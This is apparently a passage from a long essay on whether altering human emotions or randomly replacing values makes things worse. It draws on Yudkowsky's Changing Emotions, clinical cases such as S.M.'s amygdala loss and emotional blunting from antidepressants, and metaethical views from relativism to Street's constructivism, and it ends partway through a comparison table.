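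MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any decent civilization might eventually reach a near-perfect state. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that there may be a low limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so the bad futures would be spread out rather than bunched near zero.

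The remaining argument, the closest to value fragility, is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly all the likely alternatives, perhaps a thousand times better, that any future without it is worth little by comparison. The evidence is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, the sensation of light or weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling might be less extreme than they seem.

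They also object more generally that different groups may control different parts of space. If half the resources went to people who used them perfectly and half to people who wasted them, the future would have about half its possible value. They add that if we are unsure whether futures divide sharply or vary smoothly in value, our overall estimate should usually include many futures in the middle.

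A reader who replied to *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 summary of the paper, thought this version of Dichotomy was too strong to be worth attacking. The reader found a weaker version plausible, in which most permanent mistakes would lose more than 90% of the future's value. This weaker version would preserve much of Yudkowsky's practical warning while allowing exceptions such as a divided universe.

Even if Dichotomy is false, a great future can still be hard to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves even half the value of the best one we could realistically achieve. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

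But a future with only a tiny share of the best possible future's value can still be wonderful. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such futures as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be one of them. A happy galaxy is worth far less than billions of happy galaxies, but it is still good, unlike Yudkowsky's paperclips, which are worthless in themselves. So evidence that the best futures are rare is not evidence that all the others are bad.

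A narrow target isn't always hard to hit, either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People who want a good future can similarly aim for one, as long as they keep the values that make them want it, which random replacement could take away.

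## How changing one emotion affects the whole mind

Yudkowsky argued in an essay published in January 2009, just before *Changing Emotions*, that changing one emotion may change others too. Evolution tested each part of the human brain only alongside the other parts as they already were. A part that works well today may therefore work badly once the others change, even if those changes seem like good ideas.

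Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a condition in which people lack a stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of adult strangers. Yudkowsky borrows an explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In people with the syndrome, the back of the brain is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are about normal size. Signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, therefore prevail more often than they should. If Deacon is right, children can lose their fear of strangers because of shrinkage elsewhere in the brain.

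Yudkowsky also points out that a subtle imbalance in the brain's chemical messengers may be enough to make someone psychotic. He expects the danger to grow with each change. The first may work, but every later one pushes the brain further from the conditions it evolved in. Some kinds of madness might also take a while to show.

The risk of a bad clash could grow quickly as more emotions are changed. Suppose, using an invented figure, that any two changed emotions have a 2% chance of clashing badly. Ten changes make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one clash is about 60%. Twenty-five changes make 300 pairs, which raises the chance to about 99.8%. But if the 25 emotions fall into five separate groups of five, and only members of the same group can clash, there are 50 risky pairs and the chance is about 64%. In this example, the risk depends heavily on how separate the emotions are from one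 another.

### Changing sex as an example

The example in *Changing Emotions* is a man who wants to become the female version of himself. Yudkowsky picked it after someone on a mailing list talked casually about making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. The example assumes unlimited technology, so the difficulty is working out what to change.

A man would need changes to his brain to spend even a week in a female body. He would need new maps of where touch comes from and how to move, along with new reflexes and skills. A master martial artist would have to practise for another year unless something adjusted his skills directly.

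If only the body and its maps changed, the man would still be attracted to women. Yudkowsky thinks he would be a man wearing a female body like clothing. To become a woman in Yudkowsky's sense, he would need a different brain, which means rearranging billions of neurons. Swapping his Y chromosome for an X wouldn't give him one, because his brain has already developed. At best he would have a half-finished cross between two kinds of brain, and at worst he would have a fatal seizure.

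Yudkowsky says that if he were completely changed from a man into a woman overnight, he wouldn't call the woman who woke up "me". If the change were gradual, somebody would have to design the stages in between, and each would have to work as a mind. Evolution produced working male and female brains, but not working brains partway through a conversion. Other parts of the brain might need redesigning just to keep the person's mind working during the change.

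The change would also affect memory. Yudkowsky treats a memory as a recorded pattern of activity in particular circuits. If those circuits no longer exist, the woman's own past, such as admiring photographs of Angelina Jolie as a man, might horrify her or make no sense to her. Rewriting her memories would leave even less of the original person. Yudkowsky's best suggestion is to keep the old circuits running alongside the new ones, so that she can recall her life as a man roughly as she experienced it then. Even a change between two ordinary kinds of person would therefore require a brain unlike any a human has had.

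Yudkowsky admits that the example is close to a worst case in one respect, because it requires coordinated changes to many existing parts of the brain. Adding one new emotion might be much easier, though he isn't sure.

### What readers said about it

Several readers rejected the idea that male and female brains are two distinct designs. One, a trans woman, thought Yudkowsky was treating gendered behaviour as hard-wired from birth. She distinguished biological sex from social gender, and compared her own change to a change of religion. Yudkowsky replied that experiments have established sex differences. He added that if brains had no sex, people whose brains and bodies don't match could adopt the gender that suits their body and wouldn't suffer as they do.

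Another reader pointed out that becoming a woman is different from becoming a typical woman. Women vary enormously, so a man could become many different kinds of woman, some of which may be close to how he already is. A bisexual man who had dated both men and women said he found it easier to imagine being a woman than being a jock.

These objections suggest that Yudkowsky exaggerated how much the man would have to change. They weaken his general argument less, because it applies to any change that alters many parts of a mind at once. A reader also challenged one step in his reasoning by pointing out that he could remember being disgusted by things that no longer disgusted him, and had never needed a second set of brain circuits to do so.

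Readers who had changed their own bodies gave differing accounts:

- One, a few years into transition, had to learn to run again. For about a year this reader's sense of the body lagged behind the body itself. When it caught up, the reader could no longer remember how the old body had felt, although the rest of those memories survived.
- Another had expected hormones to make little difference. Everything began to smell different, which affected the reader's taste in food and made their sexual orientation swing back and forth. The changes were mostly small but added up to "almost a completely different person".
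- A reader who had chosen castration, and lived for a while without replacement hormones, didn't feel like a different person at all.

The runner strongly agreed with Yudkowsky, and the memories lost detail much as he predicted. But the runner's brain redrew its map of the body by itself, without anyone designing the intermediate stages. The reader whose sense of smell changed thought the same changes made all at once would probably destroy a person's sanity. These are a few anonymous comments from people who chose to reply, none of whom had the kind of brain redesign Yudkowsky describes. Still, they suggest that slow change gives the brain time to adapt.

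### The case that minds are robust

The biological studies described earlier found that most mutations do little or nothing. If every part of a living thing depended delicately on all the others, most mutations would be disasters. One reader of Yudkowsky's first essay made a similar point, citing a biologist who considers robustness a fundamental feature of living systems. Another mentioned kidney transplants, which work, although evolution never prepared us for them, because the body's organs are fairly separate. A modular body also evolves more easily, since one organ can change without wrecking the rest. The brain seems to have some of this flexibility too, since people with severe brain damage sometimes learn to compensate.

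Yudkowsky answers that evolution makes a brain robust only against problems it has met before, apart from the occasional lucky bonus. Our ancestors often lost neurons, so we can cope with that, but none of them had an entirely new emotion added. This answer is good for unprecedented changes but weaker for changes within the normal human range. Some people are naturally much calmer or more affectionate than others, so evolution has already acted on many levels of calm and affection in combination with all sorts of other traits.

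Robustness can also make it harder for people to improve themselves. A brain that withstands accidents may withstand deliberate changes too, so that a small adjustment does nothing and only a large, risky one has any effect.

### Why evolution didn't make the change already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing changes of this kind by asking why, if the change would be such an improvement, we haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody can answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

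The first is that the trade-offs have changed, because our hunter-gatherer ancestors had different needs from ours. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of attention. Constant awareness of their surroundings helped people notice predators, whereas an office worker gains more from concentrating. The same reasoning could apply to fear. Someone who jumped at every rustle would have slept badly but might have escaped a leopard. A person with the same fear in a modern flat loses the sleep without getting that protection. Reducing this fear could be an improvement that evolution hasn't had time to make.

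A change can also be good for us without helping us reproduce. Sexual jealousy may have helped our ancestors have more children, but it makes people miserable, and they might reasonably prefer to feel less of it. Bostrom and Sandberg say the same of anxiety, envy and heartbreak, and of our tendency to get used to good things and want more. Other changes would benefit everyone else. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. A very compassionate ancestor would have been bad at threatening savage revenge, and would have spared enemies who later returned to fight. These effects were bad for the ancestor, but they might make the drug good for society.

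Finally, evolution may have had no way to reach the improvement. It usually works by small steps, and it gets stuck when the first steps make things worse. The appendix may be an example. We might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution couldn't gradually shrink it away. Bostrom and Sandberg don't apply this explanation to an emotion, but unpleasant feelings such as pain could be a case. An alarm that warned us of injury without hurting might be better than pain, but if pain had faded before the new alarm worked, people in the meantime would have died of their injuries. Yudkowsky also worries about intermediate stages, but an engineer can plan ahead, as evolution can't, and could install the new alarm before removing pain.

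To pass the test, a change needs more than a story about the distant past. If evolution rejected the change because it reduced reproduction, people should be able to say how, and be willing to accept that effect. Otherwise the change might do serious harm that they don't know about. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice engineered to have better memories, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A change that passes can still fail for an unrelated reason, so the test doesn't replace clinical trials.

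The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolution has made nearly everything about us optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find where evolution fell short, and that overrating evolution would only make people too cautious. That seems right, but the test has another weakness when applied to emotions. People can easily think of a way almost any unpleasant feeling could have helped our ancestors, so almost any proposal to feel better will pass. The test also needs a list of traits worth having, and Bostrom and Sandberg offer theirs only as an illustration. Someone who regards jealousy as part of love would write a different list. The test can warn people about hidden drawbacks, but they need another standard to decide what counts as a drawback.

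### A woman who lost her fear

A rare illness, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that play a large part in fear, in a woman known as S.M. In *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011), researchers tried to frighten her with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and emotional films. She never showed fear and reported minimal fear at most.

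S.M.'s case suggests that losing one emotion need not ruin the rest. Her happiness and anger are largely intact, according to *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, and *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that she shows a normal range of emotion in company. For *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage*, two clinical psychologists interviewed her without knowing anything about her background, to limit the influence of the researchers' expectations.

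A pair of identical twins with the same disease are even clearer evidence against the claim of harm. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* (2017) compared them with 17 healthy women. The twins behaved less anxiously when they had to weigh a reward against a threat, and neither met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets in an individual* describes a patient, B.G., who seems to be one of the twins. She has average intelligence and normal memory and attention.

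The damage affects more than fear, however. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that S.M. couldn't recognise fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, although she could draw happy and angry ones. Patients with damage to both amygdalae also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do, which could get them into trouble. Another group, whose damage was confined to one part of the amygdala, was less generous than healthy people, especially towards people they weren't close to. Surgery meant to remove only fear might therefore also make someone less generous, which they probably wouldn't expect.

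S.M. hasn't lost every kind of fear. Researchers asked her and two other patients with amygdala damage to inhale carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes them gasping, trying to tear off their masks and afterwards calling the feeling panic, which they said was completely new to them. *The Psychologist* reports that all three patients panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers, although the patients hadn't been nervous beforehand.

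This result supports both sides. The brain evidently has more than one system for fear, and one can survive the loss of another, as modularity would predict. But the patients may also have panicked more readily than healthy people, which would suggest that the amygdala normally helps restrain panic. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. If the damage had no effect, there would be about a 4% chance that all three patients were among the six people who panicked.

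The effect of removing a part can also depend on when it is removed. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that two-week-old monkeys with amygdala damage grimaced and screamed more than other monkeys when they met companions. We would have predicted the opposite from S.M.'s case alone.

### A woman with little pain or anxiety

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish patient who came to the researchers' attention at 66, after she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol for a normally painful hand operation. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. The researchers describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

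Two genetic differences seem to be responsible. The body makes a substance called anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and an enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. The patient has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She also lacks a nearby stretch of DNA that includes part of a gene the researchers named FAAH-OUT. The level of anandamide in her blood was 70% above the average for four other people. Her son lacks the same stretch of DNA but doesn't have the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

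Her calm has come with injuries. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning, and she broke a wrist without pain. Her hip joint was badly worn by the time doctors replaced it, but it had never hurt. She also forgets words mid-sentence and loses her keys. But her wounds heal quickly, and apart from arthritis she was fit and active. It would be hard to argue that her emotional life is worse than average.

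Her case fits Bostrom and Sandberg's test rather well. An ancestor who didn't notice burns and fractures would often have died young, which is an obvious reason why people didn't all evolve to be like her. But someone who lives near a hospital might decide that the risk is worth it. Mild versions of the change are also common. The less active variant accounts for 26% of copies of the FAAH gene, and people who have it tend to show less anxious behaviour.

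But nobody has yet copied her condition. Drugs that block the enzyme have failed in clinical trials. The genetic change may do more than raise anandamide. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023) found altered activity in several other genes in her cells, including two with possible links to pain or anxiety. A drug that blocked only the enzyme might therefore miss part of what makes her calm.

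She also shows why medical cases give a gloomy picture of unusual minds. Doctors meet people whose differences cause trouble. People who feel no envy and get on well have no reason to see a neurologist. Doctors took 66 years to notice her, and Habib and colleagues think there are probably others like her.

### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease makes it hard to move, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the chemical messenger dopamine. The drugs are meant to improve movement, but dopamine also helps determine what people find rewarding, and some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression* lists gambling debts, broken marriages and lost jobs among the consequences.

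How common this is depends on how researchers count. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, from April 2026, cites a large study in which 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had impaired impulse control. In another study that followed patients over time, more than half had such problems within five years. Patients seldom mention these problems unless a doctor asks. In a Brazilian study from May 2026, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, 42 of 90 Parkinson's patients had symptoms, most often binge eating. That figure includes patients who weren't taking dopamine agonists.

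Among people who developed Parkinson's early in life, those who had taken dopamine agonists were seven times as likely to develop these disorders, according to *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*. Patients who take the drugs may differ in other ways, but lowering the dose usually helps, which is further evidence that the drugs are a cause. However, *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease* (2025) notes that a lower dose often makes movement worse.

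Dopamine agonists provide the clearest case of harm, and it is close to what Yudkowsky feared. Doctors use the drugs to adjust one system, and some patients acquire powerful new desires. Electrical stimulation of the brain has also changed some patients' wishes. But most people on dopamine agonists don't have a resulting disorder at any given time, so the drugs don't disrupt everyone's desires in the same way.

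Antidepressants can weaken many emotions together, which doctors call emotional blunting. A patient who takes them to escape despair may find that love, affection, fear and anger have faded too. Some patients feel detached from their families and struggle as parents, according to *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* (2026).

Estimates of how many patients on antidepressants experience emotional blunting typically range from about 40% to over 60%. An October 2026 review, *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, cites a survey of 1,829 antidepressant users in which about 60% reported blunting, and a later survey of 953 in which 71% did. People with side effects may have been more willing to respond, so the true figures could be lower. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* (2026) also notes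 a measurement problem, as studies using the same questionnaire have produced rates from 25% to 91%.

It is also hard to tell how much of the blunting comes from the drugs, because depression itself can leave people feeling nothing. *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline* (2026) describes patients who had to work out whether their apathy began with the drug or before it, though some say that apathy from the drug feels different from apathy from depression.

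*Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care* (2025) reports that emotional blunting is one of the main reasons people stop taking antidepressants, and that it lessened in patients who switched to another antidepressant, vortioxetine. Their depression also improved, so the switch may have reduced blunting partly by treating the illness better. For someone with severe depression, a drug that dulls every emotion could still be worth taking.

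The drugs seem to affect more of a person's emotional life than S.M.'s brain damage did, although her damage was permanent and far more drastic. This is probably because the drugs act on chemical messengers used throughout the brain, while her disease destroyed one small region. If so, the size of a change is a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. People who want to alter one emotion also need to know what else depends on the part of the brain they would change, and for most emotions nobody knows that yet.

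## Whether a new set of values can be worse, and by what standard

Someone who loses all his old values at once can judge the result only by his new ones. Daniel is the imaginary person who wakes up thrilled by staircases, ashamed of rain and indifferent to his children. His wife thinks the change is a catastrophe, but Daniel thinks he used to waste his Saturdays at playgrounds when he could have been climbing stairs. If she offered to restore his old emotions, he would refuse, and even a plan he had made beforehand to change back might not persuade him. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky asks why a past self's wish to return should bind the present self.

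Daniel and his wife each judge the change by their own values, so who is entitled to call it a change for the worse? The question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

### Relativism

A relativist would say that Daniel's wife is right by her values, Daniel is right by his, and there is no further fact about who is right. The best argument for this view is that nobody has found an authority that could settle the matter. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) considers proposals to redesign human beings for some cosmic purpose, and doubts that it makes sense to speak of goals that people must adopt regardless of what they want. He also thinks that some clashes of values within modern societies are fundamental and permanent, which is what we'd expect if there were no authority to resolve them.

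A relativist can say only that random replacement makes things worse by the old values. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a claim about averages, which requires a common scale, but the relativist has a different scale for each set of values. Most people given a randomly drawn set would approve of their new values. A person who came to want an even number of sheep in Wales might be frustrated by the actual number, but wouldn't regret wanting it to be even.

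Yudkowsky also objects to one popular version of relativism. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he imagines three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should take a third each, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky replies that fairness can't just be whatever people think is fair, because then their opinions wouldn't be about anything. It would be like defining a number as whatever anyone thinks is a number. A relativist can avoid this circularity by saying that Zaire and Yancy use the same word for two different standards, but that gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other.

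### Human standards for humans

The philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects relativism about cultures but accepts it about species. On his view, which he calls species-relativism, members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Blackford explains that Agar applies this view to human enhancement. Agar approves of raising human abilities to levels close to what people can already reach, but he rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the intellect of Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

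Such an enhancement could be good for the posthumans it produced and still be bad for the humans who chose it. For example, Agar worries that people who stopped ageing would become terrified of death and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. They might be happy with the exchange, but Agar thinks humans should still judge it by human standards.

Blackford doubts that humans share enough standards for this. People nearly everywhere value the survival of their society, love their children and feel some empathy for others, but their other values vary widely. The values they do share might even support radical enhancement, since people in many societies seem to resent their own limits. People can value many things without caring whether they stay human. Blackford thinks Agar would have a stronger argument if he simply appealed to values he and his readers share.

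Species-relativism handles Daniel's case better than ordinary relativism does. Agar defines humans biologically, as a population whose members can breed with one another, and Daniel is still one of them. Human standards therefore apply to him, and by those standards a father who stops caring about his children has lost something. But suppose the dice replaced everybody's emotions. The population would still be biologically human, but hardly anyone in it would have what we now call human values. Agar would have to say whether the standard was what humans used to value or what they value now, because the biological definition doesn't settle that.

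### Moral realism

Moral realists think some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses Hitler as an example. He wouldn't have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, so in that sense his depravity depended on his own attitudes. But given what he did value, realists think he was depraved regardless of what he or anyone else thought about it, then or after any amount of reflection.

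The best argument for realism is that it treats moral mistakes as real mistakes. Most people think that slave owners were wrong about slavery, not merely that opinions have changed since. A realist can likewise say that Daniel's children matter and that he has lost the ability to see it, as a man who goes deaf loses the ability to hear a doorbell. On this view, Daniel's contentment is not evidence about whether his children matter.

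The main problem is how anyone could know such facts. Street, an opponent of realism, points out that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to do something would run off cliffs, and one that took kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. So it isn't surprising that people across cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that they should return favours. If we had evolved like lions, males would often have felt they should kill offspring that weren't their own, and the mothers wouldn't have held it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might have valued our own survival only because it served the community.

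Street thinks this influence was mostly indirect. Evolution shaped basic tendencies, like those that seem to lead chimpanzees to help others who have helped them, and these tendencies influence the judgements people reach after thinking. Street admits that the details are speculative, but the argument depends only on the broad outline. A realist then has to say whether evolution's influence had anything to do with the truth about value.

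Suppose evolution's influence on our values had nothing to do with which values are correct. Then evolution acted on our values as wind and tides act on a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. The boat would get there only by luck, so most of our values would probably be mistaken. Thinking harder wouldn't help much, because people can only test a value judgement against their other value judgements, which all started from the same source.

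If the two were connected instead, the obvious explanation would be that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp truths about value. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected giraffes for their long necks. Street answers that valuing something makes an animal respond usefully to its circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt they should protect their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. Street argues that this account is simpler and clearer than the realist's, and better explains why we have the values we do.

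A realist who accepts that evolution had nothing to do with the truth about value has little reason to think that replacing our values at random would make us worse. If we answered ten yes-or-no questions about what is valuable, and our present values had no connection with the answers, we should expect to get about five right. So should someone with randomly drawn values. To condemn random replacement, a realist needs to connect our present values to the truth somehow.

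### How realists reply

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, tries to connect our evolved value judgements to the truth without claiming that our ancestors perceived any truths about value. Evolution made people enjoy food, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and had more offspring. People then came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, many of those judgements are true, since evolution made the things good by making them pleasant. If pleasure isn't usually good, or pain isn't usually bad, then many or most of our beliefs about value are false, and Skarsaune thinks a realist can accept this. David Enoch gives a similar reply that starts from the assumption that survival is good.

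Some values, such as repaying harm with harm or favouring one's own group, don't seem to come from pleasure or pain. Skarsaune argues that evolution has less influence on people's beliefs about these values. Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less.

Skarsaune's reply seems good enough to save realists from concluding that nearly all our values are wrong, but it has an awkward consequence in Daniel's case. If evolution could make things good by making them pleasant, random replacement of emotions could too. Daniel's delight in staircases is then a real good, just as his delight in his children was. A realist can still call the change a loss if Daniel now enjoys life less, or because his children suffer. There may be other losses too, since Skarsaune doesn't think pleasure is the only good, but the reply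 doesn't explain how we would know about them.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts, which Street considers hopeless, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. If that is right, realists can say that evolution gave us some ability to see what matters and that randomly replacing our emotions would take it away.

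A realist who could explain how we know moral truths would still have to say why anyone should care about them. Yudkowsky once tried to be ready to obey an external morality as soon as he discovered it. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he imagines a light in the sky announcing that pain is better than happiness and that we should go and kill babies. Obeying it would still be our own decision, and he can't see why we would want to. A realist will answer that the true morality contains no such command, but people who are confident of that seem to be relying on the values they already have.

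### Street's constructivism

Street concludes that nothing is valuable independently of the creatures that value it. On this view, nothing had value before there was life. Then some creatures began to value things, because those that valued certain things tended to survive. So it's no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that evolution led us to think so. They are bad because we take them to be bad and that judgement holds up when we examine it alongside our other judgements.

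Street sketches a version called constructivism, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have that reason would survive in reflective equilibrium. People would reach this state by testing all their value judgements against one another, and against the facts, until the judgements fitted together. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders badly is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after full reflection. A simple relativist, who counts every present opinion as correct, couldn't call this a mistake.

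Street's treatment of pain shows how the view applies to an emotional change. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still feel the same sensation, but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a drug that goes further and makes a patient with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. The patient still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk to do most of what he cares about. But the sensation no longer gives him a reason to stop it, and he has a slight reason against healing because he would lose a sensation he enjoys. That seems right, and it is hard to see what a realist who disagreed could say the patient was missing.

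Skarsaune replies that realists needn't disagree. Prominent realists such as Thomas Nagel and Parfit claim that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone believes or judges about it, not that it is independent of how the pain feels to the sufferer. If so, the broken-leg example doesn't count against them, although how they know about other values remains an open question.

Daniel is a harder case for Street than the patient. Before the change, his love for his children gave him strong reason to avoid it. Afterwards he starts from different attitudes, and reflection will only make them more consistent with each other. It might lead him to stop being ashamed of rain, if the shame kept him away from outdoor staircases, but it needn't restore his love for his children. If his new values fit together, Street's constructivist has to say he is making no mistake. On this view, his wife can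 regret what happened and act on her regret, but she can't show him a reason he has overlooked.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky thinks Daniel and his wife aren't really disagreeing about what is right, because Daniel has stopped pursuing what is right and started pursuing something else. His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) illustrates this with an imaginary species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct, but they have strong intuitions about it. Early on they made heaps of 23 or 29. Then a great leader, Biko, made a heap of 91, and his followers copied it. Over the centuries educated pebble-sorters turned against such heaps, and the species scattered them all. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to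 a heap of 19.

Yudkowsky never states the rule in the story, but the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number that isn't the product of two smaller whole numbers. Biko's heap of 91 was incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13, and a heap of 1,957 is incorrect because 1,957 is 19 times 103. One reader of the parable missed the rule, as the pebble-sorters do, until another reader mentioned it.

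The pebble-sorters can be wrong by their own standard without knowing what it is, and they can discover their mistakes. 91 was never prime, so the cynical Heap Relativists are mistaken to think that opinions about heaps just drift and that there has never been any progress. An artificial intelligence might know that 8 isn't prime and still have no interest in prime heaps, just as most humans have none. The pebble-sorters who plan to build one are therefore mistaken to assume that anything so clever would see at once that a heap of 8 is wrong.

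Yudkowsky remarked that random emotions would leave us wanting what is prime. By this he meant that people with random values wouldn't have a new opinion about right and wrong, just as a human who ignores pebbles doesn't have a new opinion about which heaps of them are correct.

*The Meaning of Right* makes this more exact by distinguishing two ways to use a word like "sexy". In the first, whether someone is sexy depends on who is judging as well as who is being judged. In the second, the speaker has one particular sense of "sexy" in mind, so the answer depends only on who is being judged. Relativists use "right" in the first way, while Yudkowsky uses it in the second. For him, it refers to a fixed and enormously complicated standard that includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write down. It also includes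 the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them.

If somebody slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but he says it still wouldn't be right, because the standard doesn't depend on the current state of his brain. *By Which It May Be Judged* gives the example of the feeling of elegance that mathematicians sometimes get from a short, surprising proof. If someone rewired Yudkowsky's brain so that he got this feeling from proofs containing lots of vowels, those proofs wouldn't become elegant. The feeling would be about something else, and he suspects it wouldn't even feel the same.

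The best argument for this view is that it fits how people think about such cases. Few parents believe that neglecting their children would be fine if they first stopped caring about them. Unlike realism, the view also doesn't require moral facts beyond what humans value and what follows from it.

The main problem with judging new values by our own standard is that the pebble-sorters could defend their standard in the same way, so favouring ours can seem arbitrary. Yudkowsky answers that "arbitrary" means lacking a justification, and that we have a standard for what counts as a justification. By that standard, filling the universe with paperclips is arbitrary and saving lives isn't. A paperclip-maximising machine wouldn't be persuaded, but it wouldn't have a rival justification either, because it chooses actions by how many paperclips they would produce.

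Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is circular, and thinks every defence of a basic value must be. No argument can persuade every possible mind, just as none can persuade a rock. Someone who claims to know nothing about morality will still deny that it means doing whatever Emperor Ming says, so they must already be using some standard. People can still criticise their own values within this circular reasoning. For example, a person who feels disgust at interracial marriage can reject that disgust by appealing to other values, such as letting consenting adults live as they like.

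A realist might call this reply too weak because it gives an outsider no reason to prefer our standard to the pebble-sorters'. It doesn't, but an outsider isn't deciding what should happen to human emotions. A more practical worry is that humans may not share a single standard. Yudkowsky expects the standards of people with normal brains to overlap a lot, especially if they had unlimited time to consider every argument, but he allows that some disagreements might remain. "Right" would then refer to slightly different things depending on who used it.

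### Values that came from an unguided process

Daniel has a good reply to this. His love of staircases came from dice, but his wife's love of her children came from natural selection, which operated regardless of whether that love was worth having. In that respect, evolution was as bad a source as the dice.

Yudkowsky accepts the facts behind this retort in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Yet people don't make this their goal, and they happily use contraception. He argues that animals with early brains couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and have young the following summer. Evolution instead made them enjoy things close at hand that had usually led to offspring, such as rich food. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to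 get the things they already enjoyed. In place of evolution's single criterion, people ended up with "a thousand shards of desire", including love of children, music and learning for its own sake.

People also acquired a taste for novelty and complexity, which makes spreading genes seem a dull purpose. Yudkowsky notes that this taste also came from evolution, and asks, "So what?" *The Meaning of Right* answers in part that love could only have begun from something that wasn't love. It adds that people who distrust their evolved brains are using those same brains to do so.

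Suppose an archer shoots at a blank wall and then paints a target around the arrow. It takes no luck for that arrow to be in the middle. If the archer then shoots a second arrow with eyes closed, it will probably miss the target. On Street's view and Yudkowsky's, the evolution of our values is the first shot, our standard of value is the target painted around it, and random replacement is the second shot. Realists can't use this defence, because they think the standard existed before our values evolved.

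Daniel could paint a new target around the second arrow. Street's constructivist has to accept it as his target, while Yudkowsky would say it is a target for something other than rightness. The comparison also makes our present emotions look better than they are. People can use some of their values to criticise their other values, and many would be glad to feel less envy, so part of what evolution gave us already misses the target. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, similarly argues that people can judge human nature to be part good and part bad.

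### What this means for random replacement

The views differ most when nobody still has the old values. The table compares what each view implies about Daniel with what it implies about a world in which everyone's values have been replaced at random.

| View | Only Daniel changes | Everybody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Worse by his wife's values, but not by his | Worse by the old values, but most people approve of their own change |
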